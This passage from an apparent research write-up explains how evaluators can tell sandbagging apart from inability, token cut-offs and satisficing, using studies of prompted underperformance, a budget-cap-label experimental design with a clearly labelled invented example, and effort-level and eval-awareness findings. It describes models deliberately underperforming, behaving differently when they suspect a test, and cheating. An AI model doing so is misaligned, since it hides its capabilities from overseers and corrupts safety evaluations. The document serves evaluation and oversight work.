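Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models, using questions with ten options in four subjects. There were 500 questions for each of the 12 combinations of model and subject. A model that guessed would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of

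√(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7

so a score of 30 or lower would be strong evidence of avoidance. Cacioli told the models that they were taking an evaluation and should deliberately underperform. None of the 12 scores was significantly below chance, and the lowest was 15.6 percent.

Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama-3-8B followed it by choosing E or F for 58 percent of its answers, whichever option was correct. On physics questions whose answer was E, it therefore scored 33 points higher when told to underperform than when answering honestly.

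The other two models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, they mostly scored well below chance, with a low of 2.4 percent. Telling them to "deliberately underperform" didn't have this effect, perhaps because a model can comply by being careless.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the answer options to different letters. Llama still chose E about half the time, scoring 72 percent when E was correct and 4 percent when A was. However, it kept the same letter on only 37 percent of questions, below the 50 percent that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a letter habit. An uneven spread of letters may be a useful warning sign, but the evidence so far comes from one small model told to underperform.

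A sensible sandbagger has no reason to score below chance. Cedar imitated a weaker model, and when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, still far above chance. A below-chance score can also have an innocent explanation, such as unusually tempting wrong options. A cap may also have cut off many responses before the model answered, so evaluators should check the score on completed answers alone.

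### Varying the budget, the cap and the apparent purpose

No published study appears to have varied a stated budget inside a sandbagging evaluation. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, and a small model of when runs succeed shows what to expect from it. Suppose a task needs N tokens, the model would stop by itself after S tokens, and the software cuts it off after C. A model that has the ability and uses it succeeds if

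N ≤ min(S, C)

When a model lacks the ability to do a task, it fails however many tokens it is given. In a cut-off run, the model would have continued, but the token cap is lower than the number of tokens the task needs. In a satisficing run, the model stops before using as many tokens as the task needs, although the cap would have allowed more. A sandbagging model has enough tokens but gives a worse answer than it could, or deliberately stops too early.

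A stated budget can change S. A cap the model doesn't know about changes only C. The apparent purpose of the test should change neither, unless the model treats some tests differently. Combining these three factors at two levels each gives eight conditions, all of which should use the same tasks in fresh conversations.

*Propensities Please* (2026) shows one way to vary a task's stated purpose. The researchers asked models questions with and without a note saying the questions were part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. They counted an answer as sandbagged only if it was wrong and a second model, reading the reasoning, judged the mistake deliberate. They also gave the models a motive to appear harmless, so the method is useful but the results don't show how often models sandbag unprompted.

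| Explanation | Larger stated budget | Higher hidden cap | No dangerous-capability label | How failed runs end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | More work perhaps, same score | Same score | Same score | Wrong answer or no new ideas |
| Cut-off | Little change | Higher score | Same score | At the cap |
| Satisficing | More work and a higher score, if the cap allows it | Same score | Same score | Early, with an answer the model accepts |
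| Sandbagging | Little change under the label | Little change | Higher score | Often with a believable mistake |

The smaller stated budget should still allow a serious attempt, since Claude may decline a task whose budget is far too small.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose four models each solve 30 of 100 tasks in a test with a dangerous-capability label, a stated budget of 20,000 tokens and a hidden cap of 40,000. The evaluator then changes the conditions, using 200,000 tokens as the larger stated budget and 400,000 as the higher cap. These numbers are invented, as are the scores below, which count tasks solved.

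| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Larger stated budget | 31 | 30 | 38 | 29 |
| Higher cap | 30 | 58 | 31 | 30 |
| Larger stated budget and higher cap | 32 | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Label removed, original budget and cap | 29 | 31 | 30 | 57 |

Model A seems unable to do the other tasks, at least with these prompts. The token cap limited Model B, and most of its runs probably ended at 40,000 tokens. Model C seems to stop when its work is good enough but works longer when asked. Model D seems to underperform deliberately when it classifies the test as being about danger.

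Model C's results show why the evaluator has to combine the changes. Raising only the cap did nothing, because the model still stopped early. Raising only the stated budget made the model work longer, but the software then cut it off. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 30 and 38 percent is about 7 points, so that gain could easily be chance. The gain to 60 percent is much too large to be chance.

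Real results would be less clear-cut, because a model can fail different tasks for different reasons. It might be unable to do half of the tasks it fails and stop too soon on the rest, so evaluators should examine results on individual tasks as well as the average.

### Where the patterns overlap

A model that deliberately underperforms regardless of the label would look like Model A. Cedar would have looked that way too, because its performance depended on a password unrelated to the test's purpose. When the stakes are high and nothing in the prompt makes a difference, the natural next step is to train the model on a correct demonstration.

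A satisficer that ignores numeric budgets can also look like Model A. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Fable sometimes worked for less time when asked to work longer. Before concluding that a model lacks the ability, an evaluator should also try raising the standard for a finished answer or inviting the model to revise its work. Inviting revision led to more correct answers in AISI's tests of larger token limits.

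Sandbagging by stopping early is harder to distinguish from satisficing. It would be suspicious if a larger stated budget made a model work longer without the label but had no effect with it. Only an experiment that varies both the budget and the label could reveal this pattern.

The label can also lower scores without any deception, because a model may openly refuse questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI reports its biological test scores both unadjusted and with refusals counted as successes. On one set of 60 questions, the second method raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63.3 to 90 percent. The higher figure is an upper limit, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly.

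If the model suspects a test under either label, finding no difference between the labels is weak evidence of honesty. Changing the effort level may also change that suspicion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6 percent at maximum effort. Longer reasoning may make the model more likely to suspect a test, or may only give the model more room to say so. In either case, changing the effort level changes more than the amount of work.

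Higher effort can also lower scores for ordinary reasons. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, going from low to high effort raised one model's accuracy from 59.5 to 74 percent but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5 to 8 percent. A score that falls at higher effort on a dangerous-capability test is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but not proof of sandbagging.

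Training can help with some of these cases if the evaluator afterwards compares performance with and without the label again. An honest model that gains from a demonstration should gain about as much with the label as without it. If a model held back only under the label, training should shrink the difference between the two conditions. This comparison would be more informative than the gain alone, which misled the blue team about Baobab, but it could still fail if a model behaves well only when it recognises training.

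### Effort in developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced performance curves across effort levels in place of a single score. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model's capability results as a lower bound, because longer runs, other prompts or more training could reveal more capability. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws even at the lowest effort tested, so more effort could not raise the score. OpenAI thinks the model's earlier exposure to some of the flaws may have inflated that result.

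A model's performance isn't always best at the highest effort setting, so an evaluator looking for its best performance should try several. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from maximum to high.

The name of an effort level is also a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra reasons much more briefly than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 produced visible reasoning in none of 720 runs at low effort, none of 720 at medium, and only 24 of 720 at high. Comparing its low and medium runs would therefore not have shown the effect of more visible reasoning.

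### What to record

For each run, evaluators should record the exact wording of any stated budget, the effort setting, the cap, and whether the model knew about the cap. They should also record the tokens, time and tool calls the model used, because a stated budget or setting shows only how much work someone asked for.

Evaluators should also record why each run ended, because a single "fail" can cover a wrong answer, a refusal, a cut-off or a decision to stop early, and these call for different follow-up tests. They should report refusals separately and give the score both with and without them. They should also mark runs in which the model cheated, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

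The evaluator should keep the full prompt, including anything that hints at the purpose of the test, and note whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested. If the evaluator retrains the model, they should also record the source of the demonstrations, the amount of training, and how much a trusted model gained from the same training. In the auditing game, the trusted model gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks after a single demonstration, so the same gain in a suspect model would not have been cause for alarm.
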